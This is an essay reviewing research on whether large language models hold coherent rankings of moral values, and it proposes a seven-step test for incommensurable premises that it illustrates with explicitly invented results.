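In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for cycles in the choices of GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each prompt described violations of two of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. One prompt paired a woman who swerves her car to run over a squirrel with a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team. The model had to reply with the number of the morally worse situation.

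Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers wrote out the pairs for six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices, and the five models produced 60 sets in total. They recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token instead of collecting repeated answers.

A set fits one ranking at the 50 per cent threshold if the seven principles can be ordered so that, in every pair, the model chooses the higher-ranked principle at least half of the time. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted at this threshold. Only 8 fitted at the 90 per cent threshold, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

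A pass rate of 36 in 60 is far above chance. There are 2,097,152 ways to decide 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24 per cent, contain no cycle. Most of the 24 sets that failed came close to passing. Seven principles can form 35 groups of three, and 15 of the failed sets had a cycle in just one group, while none had cycles in more than five. Deciding every pair by coin toss would produce cycles in almost nine groups on average.

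Some of the cycles don't look like accidents either. One involved a staff member interrupting the mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general saying he would never buy an American product. For each of the three, GPT-5.2 judged one of the other two worse, and it did so in both orders of presentation. DeepSeek's choices among them also formed a cycle in both orders.

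A ranking of situations doesn't establish a ranking of principles, though. Most people would think it worse to run over a squirrel on purpose than to be disloyal in choosing which bake sale to sponsor, however much they valued loyalty. Human raters had judged the physical-care violation more severe than the loyalty violation at every level, and the models' rankings may partly reflect this difference in severity. GPT-5.2 ranked sanctity fifth when the violation was a drunk man propositioning everyone in a bar, and second when it was a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body. That seems a reasonable response to the two cases, and it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 gave sanctity itself a different weight.

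### Several rankings at once

A model might instead draw on a different ranking from one choice to the next, much as its dominant moral framework can switch between reasoning steps. Suppose it uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- x, y, z
- y, z, x
- z, x, y

In the three rankings, x is above y twice, y is above z twice, and z is above x twice. The model's most frequent choices therefore form a cycle, although none of its rankings contains one. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in the eighteenth century.

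Some patterns of choice cannot come from any mixture of rankings. Let P(xy) be the probability that the model chooses x over y. Every mixture satisfies

P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1.

For a single ranking, each term is 1 if the first option is above the second and 0 if it is not. The left side can exceed 1 only if x is above y and y is above z while x is not above z, which transitivity rules out. For a mixture of rankings, the left side is a weighted average of its values for the single rankings, so it is also at most 1.

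Here is the inequality applied to four sets of probabilities. The two middle rows are Wasson and colleagues' own examples.

| P(xy) | P(yz) | P(xz) | Left side | Fits a mixture? | Fits one ranking at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | No | No |

With seven principles, choices can satisfy this inequality for every group of three and still not fit a mixture of rankings. The researchers therefore checked by computer whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduced all 21 probabilities in a set. They found one for only 13 of the 60 sets.

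Wasson and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that models draw on several rankings. But choices that almost always follow one ranking can still fail the test for a mixture of rankings. If P(xy) and P(yz) are both 0.99 and P(xz) is 0.95, then P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) is 1.03, which is above the limit of 1. Some of GPT-5.2's sets followed one ranking at the 90 per cent threshold but did not fit a mixture. The researchers knew the probabilities almost exactly, so they had no sampling error to allow for and counted even a small departure as a failure.

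### Order and averages

In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models produced a different ranking or different cycles when the two situations in every prompt were swapped, though the order should make no difference. Some of the changes were small, such as two neighbouring principles trading places. In two of the remaining four comparisons, the same cycle appeared in both orders. The other two, both from GPT-5.2, gave the same ranking in both orders.

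At the fifth level of severity, Gemini's ranking nearly reversed when the order of presentation changed. Physical care came first and loyalty last in one order, while loyalty came first and physical care last in the other. Of the 21 pairs, 20 came out the opposite way. In each of those 20, Gemini must have chosen the same position both times, regardless of which situation was there. Both sets of choices are still among the 36 that fit a single ranking, so a habit of choosing by position can look like a ranking of values.

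In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that a model that always answers "A" may be expressing indifference between the two options. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this habit into a 50–50 split. They support this interpretation by showing that scores for the options predict a model's choices better after averaging.

Their explanation is plausible for pairs that a model finds close. But averaging can also produce a ranking where there was none. Suppose that P(xy), P(yz) and P(xz) are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 in one order of presentation, and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 in the other. Each set contains a cycle, in opposite directions, but the averages are all 0.65, which fits the ranking x, y, z.

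When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a single ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. The averages for those four also fitted a mixture, even though none of Gemini's individual sets did. A user of Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok would have been following an averaged ranking that appeared in none of the sets. The paper says that none of the four averaged rankings matches an individual set, but GPT-5.2's is the one it gave in both orders at the fourth level of severity.

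### A model with several sets of scores

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave seven open models 50 options in each of four tasks. In the moral task, taken from the Moral Machine experiment, the models chose which of two people a runaway self-driving car should sacrifice. In the other tasks, they picked the funnier joke, the larger American city and the isotope with the longer half-life. The models judged every pair of options repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders.

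The researchers first tested whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the choices, and in nearly every case it could not. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

They then fitted a mixture Bradley–Terry model, which works as follows:

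1. Every option gets a score. The greater the difference between two scores, the more often the higher-scoring option wins. With scores a and b, the first option wins with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), which is 50 per cent for equal scores and about 73 per cent for a difference of 1.
2. Some choices are coin tosses. If these make up a share α of the choices, the first option wins with probability α/2 + (1 − α)eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ).
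3. There can be up to five lists of scores, each with its own ranking and its own share of coin tosses. For each choice, the model draws one list at random, using some lists more often than others.
4. A computer estimates the scores, the shares of coin tosses and how often the model uses each list, starting from assumptions that favour a small number of lists.

The researchers summarise the result as an effective number of rankings. Two lists used equally often count as 2, but if one of them accounts for 90 per cent of the choices, the effective number is only about 1.4. These are their estimates for three of the tasks:

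| Model | Moral Machine | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.11 | 2.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To check that the extra lists weren't just fitting noise, the researchers hid some of the pairs and predicted the choices in them. The mixture usually predicted these choices at least as well as a single list, and it helped most on the Moral Machine and the half-lives. The largest estimates deserve some caution, because 4.89 is close to the maximum of five. In trials on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five.

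In the moral task, the different rankings may not represent rival moral outlooks. Chawla and colleagues also analysed the choices of human participants and found one ranking that favours children and pregnant women, with a weight of 59 per cent, and another that favours doctors and executives, with a weight of 26 per cent. Those choices came from many people, who may well have held different moral premises. Gemma 4's single ranking resembles the first of the two. Gemma 3's rankings are harder to interpret because one of them favours sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a stroller.

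The factual tasks show why a mixture is not enough to establish incommensurable premises. Whether Denver is larger than Detroit doesn't depend on moral premises, and a census can settle it. Yet DeepSeek-R1 seems to use about three rankings of American cities. Two of them put Denver third, and the one it uses most puts Denver 41st. Denver is actually 19th. For half-lives, Qwen 2.5 has an effective number of 4.48, compared with 2.81 for the Moral Machine.

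Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual mixtures to confusion about particular items and the moral mixtures to multiple values. That may be right, but the statistics are the same in both cases, and they acknowledge that they have not independently confirmed what the rankings represent. A model could be confused about pregnant women and executives much as it is about Denver.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

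Wasson and colleagues found that a single ranking fits models' choices more often than a mixture does, but Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture often predicts them better. Wasson and colleagues mostly tested large commercial models, and Chawla and colleagues tested open ones with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Fifty options also allow far more cycles than seven do.

The way they collected the choices matters too. In Wasson and colleagues' study, the models had to answer without reasoning first, and the researchers analysed each order of presentation separately. Some of Chawla and colleagues' models reasoned before answering, and the effective numbers come from choices pooled over all wordings and both orders. If a model followed one ranking in one order and a different ranking in the other, the pooled choices would look like a mixture of two. Chawla and colleagues repeated their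 test for a single noisy ranking within each wording and order, and a single ranking still failed. But failing that test does not always mean there are several rankings. Gemma 4 failed it on the Moral Machine, and the mixture model then found only one ranking.

The teams differ most in what they counted as a single ranking. Suppose P(xy) and P(yz) are 0.7 and P(xz) is 0.6. Wasson and colleagues would treat these choices as fitting the ranking x, y, z, since every probability is above one half. Chawla and colleagues would count them as evidence against a single ranking. If x is above y and y is above z, then x and z are the furthest apart, so noise should interfere least with the choice between them, and P(xz) should be at least 0.7. The numbers also fit a mixture, because the left side of the inequality is 0.8.

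The two teams also held mixtures to different standards. Wasson and colleagues required a mixture to reproduce the probabilities almost exactly, while Chawla and colleagues required it only to predict better than one list of scores, which an imperfect mixture can do. Their findings are therefore compatible. Many models' choices have more structure than a single noisy ranking can explain, and a mixture captures only part of that structure.

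### Larger models and longer reasoning

Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more coherent with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled groups of three outcomes produced cyclic preferences. Larger models also chose more decisively when they had to pick one of two outcomes, which the researchers treat as a sign of completeness.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) reports a similar result for 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences. This makes it less likely that the trend is limited to what models say about imaginary outcomes, but a preference for explaining a concept over recommending a product does not show how a model ranks moral values.

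Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute the trend. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model should choose the fifth version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses the fourth. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-version series had no reversals. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Without reasoning, the share of series with no reversals was 25.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1 per cent for the larger Mini and 41.3 per cent for the full GPT-5.4.

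The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Saving a child is easy to rank above receiving a pet parrot, and a model that gets such pairs right will produce few cycles. Neighbouring versions of one statement are much closer together, so a slight variation in the model's judgement is enough to reverse their order.

Reasoning usually improved the scores. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3 to 58.6 per cent and Nano's from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, although GLM-4.5's fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Wasson and colleagues' models might therefore have scored higher if they had been able to reason before answering.

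Ajayi and colleagues also found large differences between topics. With reasoning on, the models scored 89 per cent on statements about life and species, but only 43 per cent on religion and 39 per cent on personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in the texts they learned from. If so, the models are least coherent on the topics where we would most expect rival premises. But a statement that wins every comparison in all seven versions also has no reversals, so statements about life and species might score well just because they usually beat the alternatives. The difference between topics is therefore weak evidence about premises.

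### What forced choice hides

Most of these experiments required a model to choose one of two options. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority, but also let them answer that the values are equally important, or that it depends or they cannot decide. Depending on the model, these two additional answers together made up between 48.2 and 100 per cent of responses. A model at 100 per cent never ranked one value above the other, although forcing it to choose could still have produced a ranking.

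Mazeika and colleagues told their models to respond with only "A" or "B". A model can pick "A" every time even if its values don't rank A above B, so decisive answers to forced choices are poor evidence that a model has a complete ranking.

The cases where a model didn't choose between two values don't show that the values are incomparable either. "It depends" is a sensible reply to a question about privacy and truthfulness in general, and the chair of the hospital board would say the same about equality and freedom. "I cannot decide" is a different reply, but a single answer option covered both, so we can't tell how often each applied.

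The models' stated rankings of values were more informative when the models could decline to rank a pair. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's stated ranking with its forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to state a preference and about 0.7 when it could decline. This suggests that some models have a partial ranking, with firm priorities between some values and none between others. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, they made so few definite choices that the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

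Models may also fill gaps in what they are told with rules of their own. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models information about someone's preferences and asked questions that sometimes could not be answered from it. For example, if we know only that a person prefers a house to a car and a car to a boat, we can't tell whether they would rather have the house alone or the car and the boat together. In comparisons of this kind, all four models nearly always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

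These questions were about other people's preferences, not the models' own values. But a model that treated moral values the same way might always favour the option that better served the most important value, however much the other option did for the rest. Its choices would form a consistent ranking, but the rule behind that ranking would come from neither the egalitarian nor the defender of free contracts.

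Hosseini and colleagues also offered "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer. The models then recognised more of the unanswerable questions, but in one task Claude 4.5 Sonnet began to choose that answer even when the information settled the question. Some of the "equal" and "depends" answers in Mahajan and colleagues' study may likewise have come from models that would have had a definite preference without those options.

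## How a test for incommensurable premises would work

A ranking shows which option a model picks, but not whether people who hold the losing premise have any reason to accept the choice. A test for incommensurable premises therefore has to examine arguments as well as choices. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models. Researchers asked for verdicts in 68 of them, asked for justifications in 33, checked consistency in 28, and tested in 13 whether a model could take on a different moral outlook when told to.

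A test for incommensurable premises would combine all of these with a search for a standard that both sides accept. The seven-step design below is a new, untried proposal built largely from existing parts.

### Existing parts

The closest published tool is *TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026), a program for analysing political arguments. It splits a text into claims and premises, checks whether the premises support the claims, and then has a language model assess the claims from worldviews such as libertarianism and communism. Given an argument for a universal basic income, it can show that the premises support the conclusion, and that the argument fits social democratic views but conflicts with a libertarian's belief in property rights. But the designers wrote the worldviews themselves. To study a model's own opposed answers, a tester has to find the premises in those answers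 and then look for something that decides between them, which Stieger and colleagues don't attempt.

Value-based argumentation, a branch of computer science, offers a way to see whether a conflict depends on how people rank values. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon (2003) attaches a value to each argument. If argument A attacks argument B, A defeats B for a given audience unless that audience ranks B's value above A's.

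His main example is about Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic, who is out. Each argument after the first attacks the one before it:

- A (life): Hal may take the insulin, because his life depends on it.
- B (property): Hal may not take it, because it belongs to Carla.
- C (property): if Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights.
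- D (life): Hal need not compensate her, because he could have taken the insulin even if he had been too poor to pay.

For an audience that puts life first, D defeats C, so Hal owes nothing. B then survives, but it can't defeat A. For an audience that puts property first, C survives D and defeats B, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. Both audiences agree that he may take it. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if it survives under every ranking of the values.

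The two arguments about private practice attack each other. An audience that puts equality first will forbid private practice, and one that puts freedom first will allow it, so neither argument is objectively acceptable. A tester can use this method to find out whether a conflict depends on a ranking of values, but not whether anything could persuade both audiences to adopt the same ranking.

Philosophers who study argument have a closely related idea called deep disagreement. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005, first published in 1985) describes it as a clash between the framework propositions that usually stay in the background of an argument. Such a disagreement persists after both sides have answered the ordinary criticisms and agreed on the facts. By contrast, two people who disagree about which baseball player hit more triples last year can look it up, because both trust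 the record book.

Fogelin's example is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too, and the two sides may agree on all the history and statistics. His account suggests that the tester should first clear away mistakes and factual disagreements, because only a conflict that remains afterwards could be deep.

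### Step 1: repeat and paraphrase the question

A hypothetical model has to answer this question: "Patients who pay a doctor privately have their operations about ten weeks sooner. Should the law allow private practice?" All its results, here and in the later steps, are invented.

The tester asks the same question 100 times, each in a new session. Suppose 42 answers forbid private practice and 58 allow it. The probability that two randomly chosen answers disagree is then 2 × 0.42 × 0.58, or about 49 per cent, which is the noise floor. The tester also asks ten paraphrases of the question ten times each, and 44 of those 100 answers forbid private practice. Chance could easily produce a difference of two answers, so wording does not explain the conflict.

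The test should compare the share of each verdict, not only the flip rate. If a model divides evenly on the original question and a paraphrase makes it forbid private practice every time, answers to the two versions will disagree only half of the time. The flip rate would then equal the noise floor, even though the wording had a large effect.

### Step 2: collect opposed verdicts with their reasons

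The tester next sorts the answers by verdict and by moral premise to see whether the opposed answers share a premise. This works only if the prompt asks for reasons without suggesting any. For this reason, Huang and colleagues kept words such as "duties" and "consequences" out of their instructions. But they asked for "multiple perspectives" in one reasoning step, where utilitarianism had the highest average score in all three models. They acknowledge that the phrase may have led the models to add up harms and benefits.

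The answers could follow the format used in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), where models were asked to list the morally relevant features of a case, divide 100 points of importance among them, explain why each one matters, reach a judgment, and say what further information might be relevant. The last item would help a tester spot facts a model is assuming.

Kilov and colleagues collected five responses from each model in their first experiment but used only one, because the five were largely similar. A tester looking for incommensurable premises has to keep every response, since the rival premise may appear in only a few.

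### Step 3: reconstruct each argument and check that it is valid

An answer may mention equality without arguing from it to its verdict. The tester therefore writes out each argument in full and uses a solver to check that the premises are consistent and that the verdict follows from them.

Nokhiz and colleagues have already done something similar. They used AI agents and human annotators to translate models' answers into logical statements, then compared pairs of answers given within a single school of moral philosophy. Up to 78 per cent of the pairs were inconsistent, depending on the school and scenario. The questions in each set differed slightly, so some of the inconsistent answers may have been reasonable responses to different questions.

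Fogelin points out that anybody can make an argument valid by adding the premise "if these reasons are true, then so is the conclusion". For example, if a model answers that the law should forbid private practice because private doctors wear expensive shoes, its argument becomes valid when we add "if private doctors wear expensive shoes, the law should forbid private practice". To prevent this, the tester should add only general premises and try them on other cases. The premise "the law should forbid any medical practice whose doctors wear expensive shoes" would also mean closing some public hospitals, so the model would presumably reject it.

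Fogelin also warns against insisting on principles without exceptions, since many good ones hold only for the most part. If an answer says that unequal waiting times count against private practice, the tester should not turn this into a rule that forbids every inequality. Answers of this kind weigh reasons, and they should go directly to step 6. The imaginary model gives none, which keeps the example simple. Its 100 answers look like this:

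| Moral premise | Forbid | Allow |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone should have an equal chance of treatment | 30 | 7 |
| People may make whatever contracts they wish | 0 | 36 |
| The law should get as many patients treated as possible | 8 | 10 |
| None that supports the verdict | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 42 | 58 |

Nine answers contain invalid arguments. Another seven allow private practice on grounds of equality. Their arguments are valid, but their premise that everybody waits equally long contradicts the prompt. These seven conflict with the 30 answers that forbid private practice on the same grounds, and a developer could correct the seven by pointing to the prompt. The 18 answers based on treating as many patients as possible differ on whether private practice takes doctors away from public hospitals or shortens the hospitals' queues, which the prompt doesn't settle.

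The 42 answers that forbid private practice and the 58 that allow it form 2,436 opposed pairs. Only 1,080 of these, or 44 per cent, set a valid argument from equal chances against a valid argument from free contracts. A tester who studied only one opposed pair, however closely, could therefore badly misjudge this model.

### Step 4: stipulate each premise in turn

The model might choose a verdict at random and then write a good argument for it. To check, the tester opens new sessions, tells the model to assume one of the premises, and asks for a verdict. The tester also changes a fact that matters under one premise but not under the other. These are the invented numbers of answers, out of 100, that forbid private practice:

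| Stipulated premise | Paying patients are treated sooner | Paying patients only get nicer rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 96 | 5 |
| Free contracts | 3 | 3 |

The verdicts depend on the premise and on whichever fact is relevant under that premise. If the model had chosen at random, about half the answers in every cell would forbid private practice.

A model might also react to any premise in the prompt, relevant or not. The tester can check this by stipulating a premise that implies nothing about private practice, such as that the law should protect historic buildings. If irrelevant premises have no effect, the number of answers forbidding private practice should go back to about 42.

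These results would show that the model can reason from each premise, but not that either premise produced the original verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares both the verdicts and the moral reasons that people and models give, and it likewise treats the reasons as descriptions, not as causes of the verdicts.

### Step 5: fix the facts and ban the disputed words

Bench-Capon gives practical arguments a standard form: in these circumstances, this action should be taken because it would promote this good. An opponent can dispute the facts by denying that the circumstances hold or that the action would promote the good. The opponent can also deny that the good is worth promoting, or rank another good above it. Bench-Capon treats facts as a value that every audience must put first, because ignoring them is wishful thinking.

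The tester removes the factual disputes by stating in the prompt that private practice does not change how many patients get treated. An argument about treating as many patients as possible now supports neither verdict. In 100 new sessions, 45 answers forbid private practice, nearly all citing equality, and 55 allow it, nearly all citing freedom of contract.

The two sides might still mean different things by the same words. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with a story from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they no longer disagree.

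Chalmers proposes a method for cases where it is harder to see what people mean:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, settling this sentence either way should settle the dispute.
3. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was probably verbal.

The phrase "an equal chance of treatment" could cause a verbal dispute, because it may mean that everybody waits equally long or only that no law keeps anyone away from a doctor. Two answers could use the phrase in different senses while agreeing about who waits and what the law should do. If the tester banned the phrase, their disagreement would disappear.

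In the imaginary case, the two groups of answers still disagree about whether the law should let a patient pay to be treated sooner, even with the words "equal", "fair" and "free" banned. One group says that money should not decide who has an operation first. The other says that the law should not stop two adults from doing what they both want.

The tester must not ban too many words, though. Chalmers imagines a follower of Kant and a consequentialist who disagree about which acts are right. If we ban "right", "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer say what they disagree about. Chalmers doesn't conclude from this that their dispute is verbal, since they have only run out of vocabulary. He calls it a bedrock dispute, meaning a real disagreement that nobody can restate in more basic terms. The tester therefore needs to let the model use the word "should".

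A bedrock dispute is not necessarily incommensurable. Chalmers distinguishes concepts that we cannot explain in more basic terms from claims that we cannot argue for. People might be unable to state their disagreement in more basic terms and still have good arguments that settle it.

### Step 6: ask which argument prevails, and why

The tester now shows the model both arguments and asks which one prevails and why, allowing "neither" as an answer. Any shared standard the model has should appear in its explanation.

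A tester has to vary the order of the arguments. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that most of the open models in its experiments leaned towards the first option on a menu. Some of its menus contained two identical options. The tester could similarly show the same argument twice, and if the model keeps preferring the first copy, it is choosing by position.

Here are the results of 200 invented sessions with the two different arguments:

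| | Equal chances prevail | Free contracts prevail | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality argument first | 48 | 40 | 12 |
| Contract argument first | 45 | 43 | 12 |

Order makes little difference, so the tester turns to the reasons for the 176 definite choices. For 118 of them, the model only restates a premise or says one value matters more than the other. For another 33, it says need comes before choice when someone's health is at stake. For the remaining 25, it says the law should be whatever people would choose if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, an idea made famous by the philosopher John Rawls.

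To find out whether a reason is acceptable from both premises, the tester needs a panel that includes people who start from equal chances and people who start from free contracts. The panel should judge each proposed standard before learning which verdict it favours. The tester also has to check whether the standard picks the same side in every session, and whether the model follows it in related cases, such as private dentistry or nursing at home.

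Suppose the defenders of free contracts on the panel reject the principle that need comes before choice. Everyone accepts the principle about not knowing whether one would be rich or poor, but the model derives "forbid" from it 13 times and "allow" 12 times, and the panel also disagrees about which answer follows from it. A principle that doesn't settle the question is not a shared standard, even if both sides accept it.

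The panel should also propose its own standards. Judgments that both sides share, such as the one about the ambulance crew, may lead to a principle that does not appear in the model's answers.

### Step 7: improve one side slightly

The two arguments might be exactly equal in weight. The tester can check this by making a small improvement to the ban by the egalitarian's own measure, such as adding that it would also end a one-day difference in waiting times between two districts. If the arguments had been equal, nearly every answer should now favour the ban. In the imaginary case, the ban's share of the definite choices rises only from 53 to 54 per cent.

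This rules out an exact tie, but the answers could still be divided because of uncertainty or vagueness, or because the options are on a par. As Wang argues, choices alone cannot identify incomparable options.

A large change is also worth trying, such as cutting the time paying patients gain from ten weeks to one day. If nearly every answer then allowed private practice, the model would have been weighing waiting times against freedom, and it would be misleading to describe it as arguing from two decisive premises. Even after this change, the imaginary model's answers stay divided much as before.

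### From results to a diagnosis

These are the diagnoses that the different patterns of results would support:

| Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The verdicts vary in the same way whichever premise the tester stipulates | Noise |
| The verdict does not follow from the premises in the answer | Invalid reasoning |
| Opposed answers share a moral premise, and one of them gets a fact in the prompt wrong | Contradiction within one premise |
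| The verdicts agree once the tester supplies missing facts or bans a word | Factual or verbal dispute |
| The model settles the conflict by the same reason in every session and follows it in new cases | Plural values with a stable standard |
| Rival premises each support their own verdict, and no reason settles the choice for both sides | Candidate incommensurability |

Different answers from one model can need different diagnoses. Of the imaginary model's original 100 answers, nine contain invalid reasoning, seven contradict other answers based on the same premise, and 18 belong to a factual dispute. The other 66 may rest on incommensurable premises. Even if a developer corrected the 34 ordinary failures, the model would still forbid private practice in some sessions and allow it in others.

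A standard can be stable without being shared, and vice versa. If the panel finds a standard that everybody accepts and the model's answers don't follow it, the developer has good grounds for correcting the model.

### Systems with known answers

Before trusting the test, researchers should try it on systems they have built to behave in known ways. The people running the test should not know which system they are examining.

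One control tosses a coin to choose its verdict and then has a language model write a valid argument for it. Another tosses a coin at the start of each session to choose between the equality premise and the contract premise, and reasons validly from the winner unless the tester stipulates a premise. This is a simple mixture of rankings. A third always puts equal chances above free contracts when they conflict, but makes a mistake in one answer out of ten, so that there are some opposed verdicts to explain. If the test works, the results should look roughly like this:

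| Control | Forbid when asked repeatedly | Forbid when contracts are stipulated | Choose equality when shown both arguments | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdict | 50% | 50% | 50% | Noise |
| Alternating premises | 50% | 0% | 50% | Candidate incommensurability |
| Fixed priority | 90% | 10% | 90% | Plural values with a stable standard, plus some errors |

A tester can quickly distinguish the random system from the alternating one by stipulating the premises. In five sessions with the equality premise and five with the contract premise, the random system has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving the right verdict every time. Repeating the question alone could not distinguish the two systems, and showing them both arguments would not help much.

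Testers should also give the alternating system a case that people can easily settle. Suppose the system alternates between keeping promises and saving lives, and is asked to advise someone who passes a drowning child on the way to lunch with a friend. It will say "save the child" in half of its sessions and "keep the promise" in the other half, but the panel will immediately supply a standard that puts the child first. If a tester still diagnosed incommensurability, the test would be detecting only alternation.

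### Objections

Failing to find a shared standard does not prove that none exists. Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how anyone can know that a disagreement is deep. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues against Fogelin that people can rationally resolve even disagreements about fundamental principles. Fogelin himself says only that he does not see how to adjudicate the dispute about quotas, which leaves open that someone else might be able to.

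How serious this objection is depends on what the test is meant to establish. *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) distinguishes two readings of Fogelin. Fogelin may mean that framework principles by their nature make rational argument impossible, or that argument can become impossible when people lack common ground. Failed searches for a shared principle could never establish the first claim, however many there were, but they can give some support to the claim that people lack common ground on a particular question. Because that support is limited, the last diagnosis in the table includes the word "candidate". Finding a single principle that egalitarians and defenders of free contracts accept in advance, and from which they then reach the same verdict, would refute the claim that they lack common ground on that question.

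Annotators also bring their own moral frameworks. Stieger and colleagues had three philosophy students rate how important 16 ideological dimensions were to each of six worldviews. In 39 per cent of cases, the ratings differed by at least five points on a ten-point scale. In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, raters compared pairs of moral answers, and on average 72 per cent of them agreed with the majority. Random choices would produce only slightly less agreement, a little over 60 per cent in groups of that size.

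An egalitarian might find an appeal to equality in an answer where a defender of free contracts finds an appeal to choice. Annotators from both camps should therefore reconstruct the arguments separately, and the tester should count only the answers that both reconstruct in the same way, leaving the rest unclassified. The diagnosis of rival premises would be wrong if other annotators traced both sets of answers to one common premise, and that premise predicted the model's verdicts better than the rival premises did when the facts changed.

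A model may also invent a standard because somebody asked for one. Hosseini and colleagues gave models lists of possible solutions to problems about allocating goods or matching people. The models seldom chose "none of the above", even when no solution on the list was valid. When they seemed to be aiming for a particular kind of solution, they often picked one that didn't meet the definition of that kind. The tester should therefore accept a stated standard only if it also predicts the model's verdicts in sessions where nobody mentions it.

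That would catch a standard invented for the occasion, but not one that the model invents the same way every time, like the best-single-item rule that Hosseini and colleagues found. Only the panel can judge whether such a rule is acceptable from both sides. A model's statement that two values are "incommensurable" should not count in favour of the diagnosis either, since the model may have learned the word from philosophy books.

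Finally, MacIntyre was writing about traditions, whereas the test compares arguments a few lines long. Fogelin also thought that deep disagreements came from whole systems of beliefs and ways of living. For example, the claim that a fetus is a person may rest on a belief in an immortal soul, which in turn rests on revelation and faith. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin that some disagreements cannot be resolved rationally but suggests that they can concern a single proposition. If Davson-Galle is right, short arguments can be enough to reveal a deep disagreement.

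Short arguments can also leave out beliefs that would help resolve the conflict. Many egalitarians care about equal chances because they want people to be able to run their own lives, and this may give them a reason to respect some contracts that the short argument would forbid. The test therefore can't show that two traditions are incommensurable. A tester could repeat step 6 with several pages on what each side believes and why, and with a panel that knows both traditions well. If either side's wider beliefs then supplied a reason that settled the question for both, the premises would not have been incommensurable.
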